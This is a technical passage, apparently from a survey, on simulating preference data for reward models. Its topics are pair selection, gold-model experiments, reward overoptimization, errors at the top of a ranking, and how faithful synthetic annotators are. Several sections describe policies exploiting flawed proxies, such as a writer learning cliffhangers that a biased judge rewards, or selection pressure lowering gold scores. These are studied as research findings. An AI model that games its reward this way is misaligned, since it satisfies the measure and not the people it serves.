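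A small penalty on large scores hides the problem because it gives every response a finite score even when no comparisons link the groups, but the resulting order between groups is arbitrary. Ordinary preference data has unlinked groups, since annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the labels determine only the score differences within each prompt. This doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which also compares answers to one prompt, but a simulation should not count reversals between prompts unless the training data included comparisons between prompts.

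In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues used a small neural network to plant scores for 16 items, then trained another network of the same design. Spreading the scores out evenly without changing their order made the fitted ranking more accurate, especially with few labels. They also varied how often high- and low-scoring items appeared as the rejected response. Favoring either group heavily lowered connectivity and accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, and choosing pairs to increase it helped only when the margins were already large enough.

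They then trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. They tested the models on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback, after a separate reward model had relabelled those pairs.

| Training data | Average fitted margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
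| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy requires both large margins and high connectivity. Four datasets are weak evidence for this, particularly as PKU-SafeRLHF has the lowest connectivity but slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in who labelled them and what the annotators had to judge, so the choice of pairs may not explain the differences in accuracy. Having one gold reward model label all four sets of pairs would remove both labelling differences.

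### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, used gold reward models in this way in more than 12,000 runs. They started with about 42,000 training prompts from each of two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Six language models each wrote ten responses to every prompt. The gold model scored the responses, and a synthetic annotator labelled pairs by the Bradley–Terry rule, so it made the most errors on pairs with close scores. Six values of β from 0.5 to 10 gave error rates from 38% down to 5%, and the number of labels ranged from 5,000 to 40,000. They trained only small models on fixed text embeddings, so each run took less than half an hour on a single processor core. They repeated every setting with five random seeds. To score a reward model, they had it pick the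 best of 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how much the picks improved the gold score.

They compared three ways of choosing two responses to the same prompt:

- Random: two responses at random.
- Similar: the two middle-ranked responses out of ten.
- Diversified: the highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of ten.

They also tried pairing responses to different prompts. With random pairs, this gave better reward models than pairing within a prompt. It helped most in the similar setting, where comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model. In the diversified setting, it helped less but did no clear harm. Random pairs had average score gaps about as small as those in the similar setting, which suggests that ordinary data collection often produces pairs that are too alike. The similar and diversified settings are only possible in a simulation, because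 choosing the pairs requires knowing the scores.

Annotators mislabel fewer pairs when the gaps between scores are larger. In a longer version of the paper, Sun and colleagues calculate that if the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1, an annotator labels 67.5% of random pairs correctly. If the prompts' average scores also have a standard deviation of 1, pairing across prompts doubles the variance of the gaps and raises the figure to 72.5%. They prove that pairing across prompts can't lower the expected share of correct labels, as long as the scores for each prompt follow symmetric, single-peaked distributions with the same basic shape.

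The choice of pairs affects more than the number of label errors, because a correct label for an obvious pair may still teach the model little. Consider a reward model with a single feature whose true weight is 1. The information a comparison provides about that weight is proportional to g² × σ(g) × (1 − σ(g)), where g is the utility gap and σ is the logistic function. This is highest at a gap of about 2.4, where the annotator is right 92% of the time. A pair with that gap is about 44 times as informative as one with a gap of 0.2, and about five times as informative as one with a gap of 6.

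The experiments also compared the Bradley–Terry loss with a simpler method, which trains a classifier to predict from a response alone whether it won its comparison. The classifiers usually did better with noisy labels, and the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. Because the classifier's input doesn't include the other response, a good response that is mostly compared with other good ones can score too low. Random pairing across prompts reduces this risk by giving all responses a similar mix of rivals.

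These results mainly concern errors from limited data. Every synthetic annotator in a run shares the gold model's utilities and follows the Bradley–Terry rule, so with unlimited labels and a flexible enough reward model, all the pairing schemes would recover the same order within each prompt. The study therefore doesn't show whether pairing across prompts would prevent or cause reversals among annotators who disagree. It also assumes that scores for different prompts are comparable. A gold model scores every response on one scale, but a person may have no stable preference between, for example, a recipe and an apology letter.

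### Settings to vary in a simulation

An experimenter should keep the total number of labels fixed when changing the pairs, and score every design on the same set of test pairs. Otherwise, a design can look better because it has more data or an easier test. Within those limits, the following settings matter most:

- How often annotators compare each pair. Useful extremes are equal frequencies and comparisons with a single reference response.
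- Whether the two responses in a pair are independent draws or tend to be neighbours, such as successive versions of a chatbot.
- How many different rivals each response faces, from one (as in most preference datasets) to all the others.
- The typical utility gap within a pair.
- The number of near-copies of a response. Copying a weak response and copying a strong one can have different effects, so both are worth testing.
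- Whether annotators compare answers to different prompts.
- Whether the pairs are fixed in advance or depend on earlier labels.

When the choice of pairs depends on earlier labels, the frequency of each pair varies from run to run, so the experimenter should record how often each pair appears and use those frequencies as the weights w(x, y) in the direct solution. This shows whether a reversal comes from the pairs the algorithm chose or from random errors in the labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares actively chosen pairs with random ones at the same labelling budget, using best-of-8 selection on 1,000 prompts and averaging over 50 runs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a scheme called Borda–Copeland produced better rankings than random pairs even when the labelling budget was almost unlimited.

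The four-group population can be used to check the code for these settings. With unlimited data, A should rank above B exactly when annotators compare A with B more often than they compare either with C. When they compare A and B only with C, 150 times each, B should come first in more than 99.9% of runs.

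## What can a large reward model show when it serves as the planted truth?

Most of the simulations so far use invented numbers in place of text. A gold reward model lets the experimenter run the pipeline on real text and see whether it has enough labels, a capable enough proxy and suitable pairs.

### The procedure

1. Collect prompts and have a language model write many responses to each.
2. Score every response with the gold model.
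3. Pair up responses to the same prompt and label each pair from the gold scores, either by always picking the higher one or by drawing the choice from the Bradley–Terry rule.
4. Train a smaller proxy on the labels alone.
5. On new prompts, use the proxy to select responses or to train a language model.
6. Score the results with the gold model.

In the original 2022 study, Gao and colleagues used proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and 100,000 labels without noise. As selection became stronger, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, they fitted the gain in gold score as

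gain = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence d² measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the language model would normally write. It is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). A formula fitted on n up to 1,000 also predicted the results up to 60,000. Wu's best-of-64 test and the experiments by Sun, Shen and Ton, described earlier, follow the same design.

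### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found that more labels led to better gold scores, but they found no clean formula for the effect. In their September 2026 scaling study, Aouad and colleagues propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget (the most divergence the developer allows), the attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The formula comes from a simple model in which gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The best of m such draws is about s√(2 log m) above the average. A divergence budget of K allows roughly the same improvement as choosing the best of e^K draws, so the gain is at most s√(2K). The labels also limit the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a share p of them is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower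 of the two limits applies, however the developer learns from the labels. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit.

Under this model, extra data raises the limit set by the labels very slowly. To double it, a developer would have to raise the number of relevant comparisons to roughly its fourth power. The model is also a reason to increase K in step with log M, which for best-of-n means letting n grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

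To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. A small Qwen3 chatbot wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 Arena prompts, about a third of which were on coding. They split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, for up to 300,000 comparisons. For smaller datasets, they used fewer prompts but kept 300 pairs per prompt. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used each proxy for best-of-n selection, with n up to 8,192.

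For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a linear function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) fit was also good for the larger proxies (98.9% and 97.2%) and for a reweighting of the responses that approximates reinforcement learning. With Bradley–Terry labels, it explained about 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

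These figures show that returns diminish steeply, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. A straight line in log M explained 99.0% in the first case and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest proxy had noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root fit significantly better.

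The model also leaves out how a reward model generalises. It treats gold scores as independent, so in the model labels carry no information about responses outside the labelled pairs, yet all the test responses were new. The share p has to stand in for generalisation, and the experiment does not measure p separately. The reported gains are also higher than a developer should expect, because the researchers used the gold scores to find the best n for each proxy.

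### When a more accurate judge gives worse training

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out labels would hold up equally well under selection, and found weak evidence for this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) found a different pattern for judges that read two responses and write which is better, instead of scoring each one.

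Their gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. It relabelled other story pairs to train proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Half the proxies answered immediately, and the other half wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the proxies that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered immediately, on a fixed set of 1,000 pairs.

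The researchers then used the proxies to train story-writing models. At each step, the writer produced two stories per prompt, the proxy picked one, and the update made the writer more likely to produce stories like the chosen one. The gold judge compared writers from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons. Writers trained with the immediate-answer judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 points. Accuracy was also a poor guide within a single training run, where a reasoning judge that agreed with 79.2% of the gold labels trained a better writer than a later version that agreed with 82.3%.

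Agreement on a fixed test set can miss errors that matter later, because the pairs change as the writer's stories change. Suppose judge 1 errs on a random 10% of pairs. Judge 2 errs only when exactly one story in the pair has a cliffhanger. It always picks that story, while the gold judge prefers the other. If 10% of test pairs are like this, both judges have 90% accuracy. But judge 2 rewards cliffhangers, so the writer uses them more often. Once half its stories have one, judge 2 is wrong on half the pairs.

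Errors also differ in how much they change the writer. Raychev and colleagues show that flipping a label changes the update by an amount proportional to the gradient of the pair's log-probability margin. This margin measures how far training has shifted the writer's probabilities towards one story over the other. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push the writer in different directions. The training program also runs each judge on both orders of a pair and discards the pair if the verdicts cancel out, so each judge partly determines which pairs the writer learns from.

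The study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. Each setting had only one training run per kind of judge, and the intervals for three of the eight peak gaps include zero.

### Reversals among the top-scored responses

To measure reversals in a gold-model experiment, the experimenter can score many responses to each test prompt with both models. The overall reversal rate is the share of pairs that the two models order differently. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures a proxy's quality this way, counting half an error when only one model scores the two responses equally. The top-scored reversal rate is the same share among only the responses with the highest proxy scores, such as the top 1%. In the test data of Aouad and colleagues, keeping the top 1% would leave 82 responses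 and 3,321 pairs per prompt. As with repeated runs, the precision depends mainly on the number of prompts, not pairs.

The two rates can differ greatly. In the invented example below, a prompt has 100 responses with gold scores from 1 to 100, and each proxy has at most one fault.

| Fault in the proxy's ranking | All pairs reversed | Pairs reversed among the ten top-scored | Average gold score, best of 10 | Gold score, best of 100 |
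|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 91.8 | 100 |
| Worst 50 in reverse order | 24.7% | 0% | 91.8 | 100 |
| Best ten in reverse order | 0.9% | 100% | 90.7 | 91 |
| Worst response scored highest | 2.0% | 20% | 82.8 | 1 |

The proxy with the most reversals overall does no harm, while the one that picks the worst response of all ranks 98% of pairs correctly. The top-scored rate is not sufficient either, because reversing the order of the ten best responses lowers utility only slightly when they are all good.

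Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare similar faults in theory in *Chasing the Tail*, using reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n. They conclude that errors among the best responses matter most, and that ranking those responses correctly is enough for good training. This holds for the patterns they tested, in which responses swap places only within the top or the bottom of the ranking. But in the last row of the table, the proxy orders the 99 better responses perfectly and selection still fails, because the proxy ranks a bad response above them.

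A proxy can reverse more pairs at the top without having a special fault there. Suppose gold scores follow a normal distribution and the proxy adds independent normal errors, so that the two scores have a correlation of 0.8. The proxy then reverses 20% of all pairs but about 39% of pairs within its top 1%, only because the scores there are so close together. Larger values of n still improve the selected responses.

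A better check is to plot the average gold score against the proxy's percentile. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the expected gold score of best-of-n is a weighted average of this curve, with weight n·u^(n−1) at fractional percentile u. With n = 64, about half the weight is above the 99th percentile. Increasing n can make the selected responses worse only if the curve falls somewhere. In one of the paper's simulations, the proxy's errors were largest for the worst responses, so some of those got extremely high proxy scores. The proxy could rank up to 83% of pairs correctly and still select worse responses as n grew.

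The damage may become obvious only at large n. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct and wrong answers whose proxy scores follow normal distributions with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

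If scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones, a correct answer outscores a wrong one 87% of the time, and the formula gives a crossover at about 3,000 responses. Selection starts to get worse well before that. When half of all answers are correct, best-of-n picks a correct answer most often with n near 30, about 87% of the time. That rate is still 86% at n = 64 but falls to about 72% at n = 3,000, so a developer who stopped at 64 would hardly notice the decline.

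Such failures seem uncommon. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, the four top-scored responses were correct less often than the average response, and all six were on a code-writing task. Overall ranking accuracy and their top-of-the-ranking measure predicted about equally well where a lower n would help, so the overall reversal rate is still worth reporting. The top-of-the-ranking measure adds information about which values of n are risky.

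A low reversal rate guarantees less for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a proxy with no reversals is always optimal for best-of-n, but that a less accurate proxy can train a language model better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each reversal by how much it is expected to harm training. The weighted measures usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

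### One gold model is one annotator

When all the Bradley–Terry labels come from a single gold model, as in the experiments by Sun, Shen and Ton, they fit one set of scores. Any reversals must therefore come from too little data, a proxy that cannot represent the gold model's ranking, or some fault in training. They cannot come from pooling people with different values, as they can in the two-type population. So a proxy can match the gold model perfectly in this test and still reverse rankings when its labels come from many people.

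The remedy is to use several gold models. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built a population of simulated users from ten public reward models. Each user's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the ten models' scores, with that user's weights adding up to 1. The dataset contains 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, written by strong language models so that no response is obviously the best.

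The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares of a whole, with a concentration setting α. If α is very small, almost every user copies one of the ten models. If it is large, all users have nearly equal weights and agree with each other. For any pair of responses, the variance of the users' utility gaps is

V / (10α + 1),

where V is the variance of the ten models' own gaps.

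Zollo and colleagues designed the population to test chatbots that adapt to individual users, but it also suits a test for reversals. Each model's weight averages one tenth whatever α is, so the average utility is always the plain mean of the ten scores, and the experimenter can vary how much users disagree without changing it. To reproduce the two-type population, suppose seven of the models prefer response 1 by 1 unit and the other three prefer response 2 by 3 units. Response 2 then has the higher average utility, by 0.2. If the users choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, unlimited comparisons of this pair give the following results.

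| Concentration α | Variance of utility gaps, as a share of V | Comparisons won by response 1 | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 52.5% | Reversed |
| 0.01 | 91% | 51.8% | Reversed |
| 0.05 | 67% | 49.8% | Correct |
| 0.1 | 50% | 48.4% | Correct |

Zollo and colleagues tried the last three settings and used α = 0.05 for their main experiments. *PAFO* (2026), a later study of personalised reward models, used α = 0.001 to create stronger disagreement. The same ten gold models may or may not produce a reversal, depending on α, so a study should report results for several values.

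With 100 users and α = 0.001, each model's average weight would typically differ from 10% by about 3 percentage points, so the target should be the average over the users actually drawn. The ten models also score on different scales, so models whose scores vary more have more influence on the sum. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation avoids this, but it is also a decision about whose preferences are strong. Eight responses per prompt are too few to study the top 1%, so the experimenter would have to generate more and score them with all ten models.

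Mixing reward models produces more disagreement than prompting one model with different personas. Zollo and colleagues compared their mixed population with 500 personas, created by prompting a single reward model with descriptions of people. The most popular response won a majority of votes on only about half the prompts in the mixed population, compared with nearly 90% for the personas.

### When the gold and proxy models share errors

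If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the experiment will record no reversal when a long, poor answer beats a short, good one. Gao and colleagues list the substantial correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings. Using several gold models reduces this problem only if they differ. Judging by their names, three of the ten models in PersonalLLM build on the language model Mistral, two on Gemma and two on Pythia, so they may provide fewer than ten independent sets of scores.

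Aouad and colleagues used different model families for their gold model and proxies, which makes shared errors less likely. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 for both. Their gold judge answered immediately, as did the proxies that did better, so those proxies may have done better partly because they shared the gold judge's preferences. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated writer trained by an immediate-answer judge began with the same line, which suggests that the gold judge did not penalise repetition across stories.

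An experimenter can look for shared errors by having a model that labelled none of the training data judge the final responses. Raychev and colleagues did this for two of their eight settings with a larger Qwen3 model. It preferred the stories from the immediate-answer side in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). They call the result inconclusive because it does not show which kind of judge is better. But based on the gold judge's ratings, those stories should have won about 75% of the comparisons, well above the interval. Much of the advantage therefore seems to depend on which model judges the stories, even within one family.

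## Do results on synthetic annotators carry over to people?

Simulations show what happens if annotators have the planted utilities and follow the assumed choice rule. In the two-type population, a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with a strong one, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the pair wrongly. Establishing this takes no human data, but more simulated runs cannot show whether real responses divide people this way. That requires evidence from people, or from synthetic annotators shown to resemble them.

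### Simulated users and the people they imitate

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had participants talk to four chatbots and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each participant and rank them too. The chatbots were a standard Llama model, one fine-tuned on many people's pooled preferences, one fine-tuned to the individual participant, and one whose prompt described the participant. GPT-4o received the participant's demographics, values and wishes for how AI should behave. In one condition it ranked the chatbots after reading the participant's conversations, and in the other after holding new conversations itself. The table covers 1,855 matched trials from 497 participants.

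| Ranking compared with the person's own | Kendall's tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The same person's ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put about 61% of pairs in the person's order. The researchers treat the last row as a ceiling, but people gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting, so the ceiling for predicting what someone would say on another day is probably lower.

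The simulated rankings match the human ones much better when combined. Kirk and colleagues fitted one set of scores to all the human rankings and another to the simulated ones, and the two sets correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. After its own conversations, GPT-4o recovered the human order, with the individually tuned chatbot first, then the pooled one, the standard one and the prompted one. After reading the human conversations, it swapped the top two, although it matched individuals better in that condition. The swap is a minor error because people ranked those two first about equally often.

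A good pooled result is also weak evidence that a simulator captures how people differ. A simulator that ignored the personas and always gave the population's order would match the pooled ranking perfectly, but would leave out all the disagreement that can cause a reversal. GPT-4o's conversations varied much less from user to user than people's did. Unlike people, it rarely raised abortion, immigration or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, where utilities probably differ most.

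GPT-4o also favoured whichever chatbot came first in its prompt. After its own conversations, it ranked the first one best in 44.9% of trials and the last one best in 7.2%. The figures for people were 24.1% and 28.6%. The researchers shuffled the order, so this bias mostly made the pooled ranking less clear. With a fixed order, it could have caused the wrong chatbot to be ranked best.

PRISM-X also allows a rough check for reversals among real people, because participants rated each chatbot from 0 to 100 as well as ranking them. Compared with the standard model, the average rating was 5.8 points higher for the individually tuned chatbot, 4.3 higher for the pooled one and 3.6 lower for the prompted one. The pooled rankings and the amounts people said they would pay for a subscription both give the same order. If ratings approximate utilities, none of the six pairs of chatbots was reversed.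 But six pairs are few, and a rating of 70 may not mean the same thing to everyone.

Language models agree with people more often when the task is to judge what people in general prefer. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators compared each of 175 pairs of dialogues. Two model judges matched the human ratings 59.0% of the time on average, while the annotators matched each other only 47.4% of the time. Agreement also depends on how different the responses are. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a model judge favoured the same response as people in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs, but people had given the better responses an average score of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. Disagreement can't reverse the ranking of a pair on which nearly everyone agrees, so this figure doesn't show how often models match people on pairs where a reversal is possible.

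### Matching the amount of disagreement

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether simulated labels rank training methods correctly. They ran several methods on labels from prompted language models and again on labels from crowdworkers, then measured how often each chatbot beat a reference model. Across all the systems, including some they had not trained, the simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. Among the six they trained, the correlation was 0.94 because two adjacent baselines swapped places. Neither baseline used preference labels, and their human results were too close to settle their order. The four methods that learned from preferences ranked in the same order both times.

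The human labels in this comparison contained less disagreement than usual. The researchers labeled examples themselves and kept the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with them more than 70% of the time, which would tend to remove people with different tastes.

Dubois and colleagues' results on variability are more useful for designing synthetic annotators. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). Yet training on its labels was misleading because it did not reproduce a failure seen with human labels, where pushing the reward model's score too high eventually made the chatbots worse. To reproduce this failure, the researchers used 13 differently prompted annotators and flipped 25% of the labels. They measured variability as the rate at which a new label disagreed with the majority of three others. It was 0.35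 for people, 0.43 for the noisy simulated pool and 0.1 for the single prompt.

Synthetic annotators therefore need to disagree about as much as people do. Matching the amount of disagreement is not enough, because randomly flipping their choices can produce the same amount without the opposed values that could reverse a ranking.

### How faithful are digital twins?

Aouad and colleagues took the personas for their sign-estimator experiment from the digital twins in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which predicted held-out survey answers with 71.7% accuracy. Aouad and colleagues cite about 88%, which is that figure divided by 81.7%, the accuracy with which people matched their own first answers a few weeks later. Random guessing scored 59.2%, partly because near misses on numerical scales earn partial credit, so the twins covered a little over half the distance between guessing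 and a person's own consistency. These accuracies are for survey questions, and Aouad and colleagues did not check the planted utilities against what the same people thought of the chatbot answers.

A later test of the twins was less favourable. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the original participants to 19 new studies and gave the twins the same questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20. Accuracy was 74.8% for the full twins, 74.6% for personas with only demographic information and 73.4% for a model that knew nothing about the person. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not improve on the best results from GPT-4.1.

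The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and lower variation can remove a reversal. In the two-type population, the majority's gap is 1 and the minority's is −3, with an average of −0.2. If the twins deviate from that average only half as much as the people they imitate, their gaps are 0.4 and −1.6. The average is still −0.2, but response 1 now wins 46.9% of comparisons instead of 52.6%, so the fitted ranking is correct. The experimenter would see no reversal, although the same pipeline would produce one with the real annotators.

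Aouad and colleagues partly addressed this by multiplying the variance of the twins' utilities by up to 12, but without human data, nobody can tell which multiple is realistic. Scaling the deviations also leaves the shape of their distribution unchanged, and that shape may be wrong. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, so a minority with strong views may be among the people the twins imitate worst.

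### Do people have fixed utilities?

If a person has no settled preference, even a perfect copy of their answers would not supply a planted truth. Wu tested how firmly people hold to their choices by having 50 participants each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After four of each participant's choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain why. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

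Their explanations suggest that some remembered more than they reported. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation fitted the response they had originally chosen. In 21%, it fitted the response swapped in, as when someone praised a list of steps that only that response contained. In another 35.5%, the explanation was too vague to classify.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the original choices. The swap came after participants had chosen, and the page no longer showed both responses, so a participant could have had a real preference and then forgotten the details. Ordinary annotation platforms would also have stored the original choice correctly. In practice, the experiment most clearly shows that asking annotators to explain a recorded label is a poor way to check it.

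Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, and found pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. The same annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

Inconsistent annotators also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Errors that were equally likely in both directions would not explain this difference in ratings. Some of the flips may be due to chance, because removing annotators at random would also change nearly tied verdicts. The difference in ratings could also be partly an artefact of the scale,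 since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models, so the new majority is not necessarily right.

### Planting unstable preferences

None of this rules out simulation, because an experimenter can plant unstable preferences too. The utility of response x for annotator i in context k can be written as

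uᵢ(x, k) = uᵢ(x) + cᵢ(x, k),

where the context might be the wording of the question, the order of the responses or what the annotator has just read. The term cᵢ is the shift that the context causes. An annotator with no opinion can pick at random on some pairs. To copy the pattern in PluriHarms, the experimenter can give the less reliable annotators more lenient utilities.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider a similar reply, that richer noise models could account for the inconsistencies they found. They accept that such models exist but argue that different kinds of response need different treatment. A guess contains no information about values, while a context-dependent answer contains some, provided the context stays the same. A third kind comes from annotators who interpret the question differently. For instance, some may take "helpful" to mean informative and others emotionally supportive.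 Each annotator's answers can be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question does not reveal the problem.

A simulation can include all three, but context-dependent utilities make the target harder to define. Suppose everyone prefers A to B by 0.5 under one wording of the question and B to A by 0.7 under another. If annotators see only the first wording, A wins 62% of comparisons and ranks first. That ranking is correct if the target is utility under the first wording, but it is a reversal if the target is the average over both wordings, where B leads by 0.1. If half the labels used each wording, B would win 52% of comparisons and rank first. The experimenter has to choose the target before running the simulation and can't derive that choice from human data.

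### Setting the ranges from a human pilot

A small pilot with real annotators can replace some of the invented settings. It should use the same kinds of responses and annotators as the planned dataset and record who gave each label. The table adapts a list of checks from Ghafouri and colleagues.

| Labels to collect | What they measure | Setting they inform |
|---|---|---|
| Several people label the same pair | Total disagreement | Heterogeneity and noise combined |
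| The same person labels a pair again days later | Self-contradiction | Temperature and label noise |
| Repeats with the order reversed or the question reworded | Effects of presentation | Context terms |
| Several pairs that raise the same issue | Whether a person's answers fit together | Different readings of the question |

Two answers per person are enough to estimate v, the variance of people's choice probabilities. The estimate, as in the correction by Shirali and colleagues, is the share of people who pick a response both times minus the square of its win rate. Suppose 100 people each compare responses B and C from the four-response simulation twice, and 37 pick C both times, 33 pick B both times and 30 pick each once. C receives 52% of the answers, so v = 0.37 − 0.52² = 0.10, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.055 to 0.145. In that simulation, with no label noise, this interval corresponds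 to heterogeneity settings from about h = 0.63 to h = 1.55. The fitted ranking of B and C reverses above h = 0.86, so this pilot can't show which side of the threshold the population is on. If the true value were h = 1, excluding 0.86 would take roughly 900 people.

The pilot also puts an upper limit on label noise. If every self-contradiction came from a random flip, the flip rate ε would satisfy 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.30, which gives 18%. If they all came from weak preferences, ε would be zero. The experimenter can't choose ε and h separately, because flips hide some of the disagreement between people. At ε = 18%, the pilot's figures would imply that everyone had an absolute preference. A sensible rule is to simulate only combinations of ε and h that reproduce the pilot's results to within sampling error.

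Several patterns of disagreement will pass that test. For example, v is also 0.10 if half the population prefers C by slightly less than 1.5 units and the other half prefers B by slightly more than 1.5. In that population, B has the higher average utility and wins most comparisons against C, so the pair on its own produces no reversal. The simulation should therefore include both balanced and lopsided populations.

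Besides spacing out the repeats, two precautions make the estimates more reliable:

- Calculate intervals by resampling people, not labels, when each person judges many pairs.
- Set aside part of the pilot. If the calibrated simulation can't reproduce those labels, its assumptions are wrong in some way that the fitted settings did not reveal.

### Reporting a pass

Suppose an experimenter runs the four-response simulation with h up to 0.75, flip rates up to 18% and 60,000 comparisons, and passes the pipeline if B and C reverse in fewer than 5% of runs. By the same calculation as before, they reverse in about 2% of runs under the worst combination of settings. The experimenter could accurately report that, with a 70/30 split of annotators, equal comparisons of all pairs, h no higher than 0.75 and at most 18% random flips, B and C reversed in about 2% of runs or fewer. The report should also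 mention that the pilot's interval for h extends to 1.55, so the test covers only a small part of the plausible range. These results would not support the much broader claim that the pipeline is robust to disagreement.

The report should also state which people and material the ranges come from. A pilot in which US crowdworkers judge cooking advice does not support claims about medical answers or about users in other countries. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) limit their claims in a similar way in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*. They study how to choose a few simulated individuals whose answers represent a population, and their theoretical guarantee weakens as the gap between the simulations and the real people grows. They had no human rewards to measure that gap, so they report only how well the chosen individuals represent the simulated pool.
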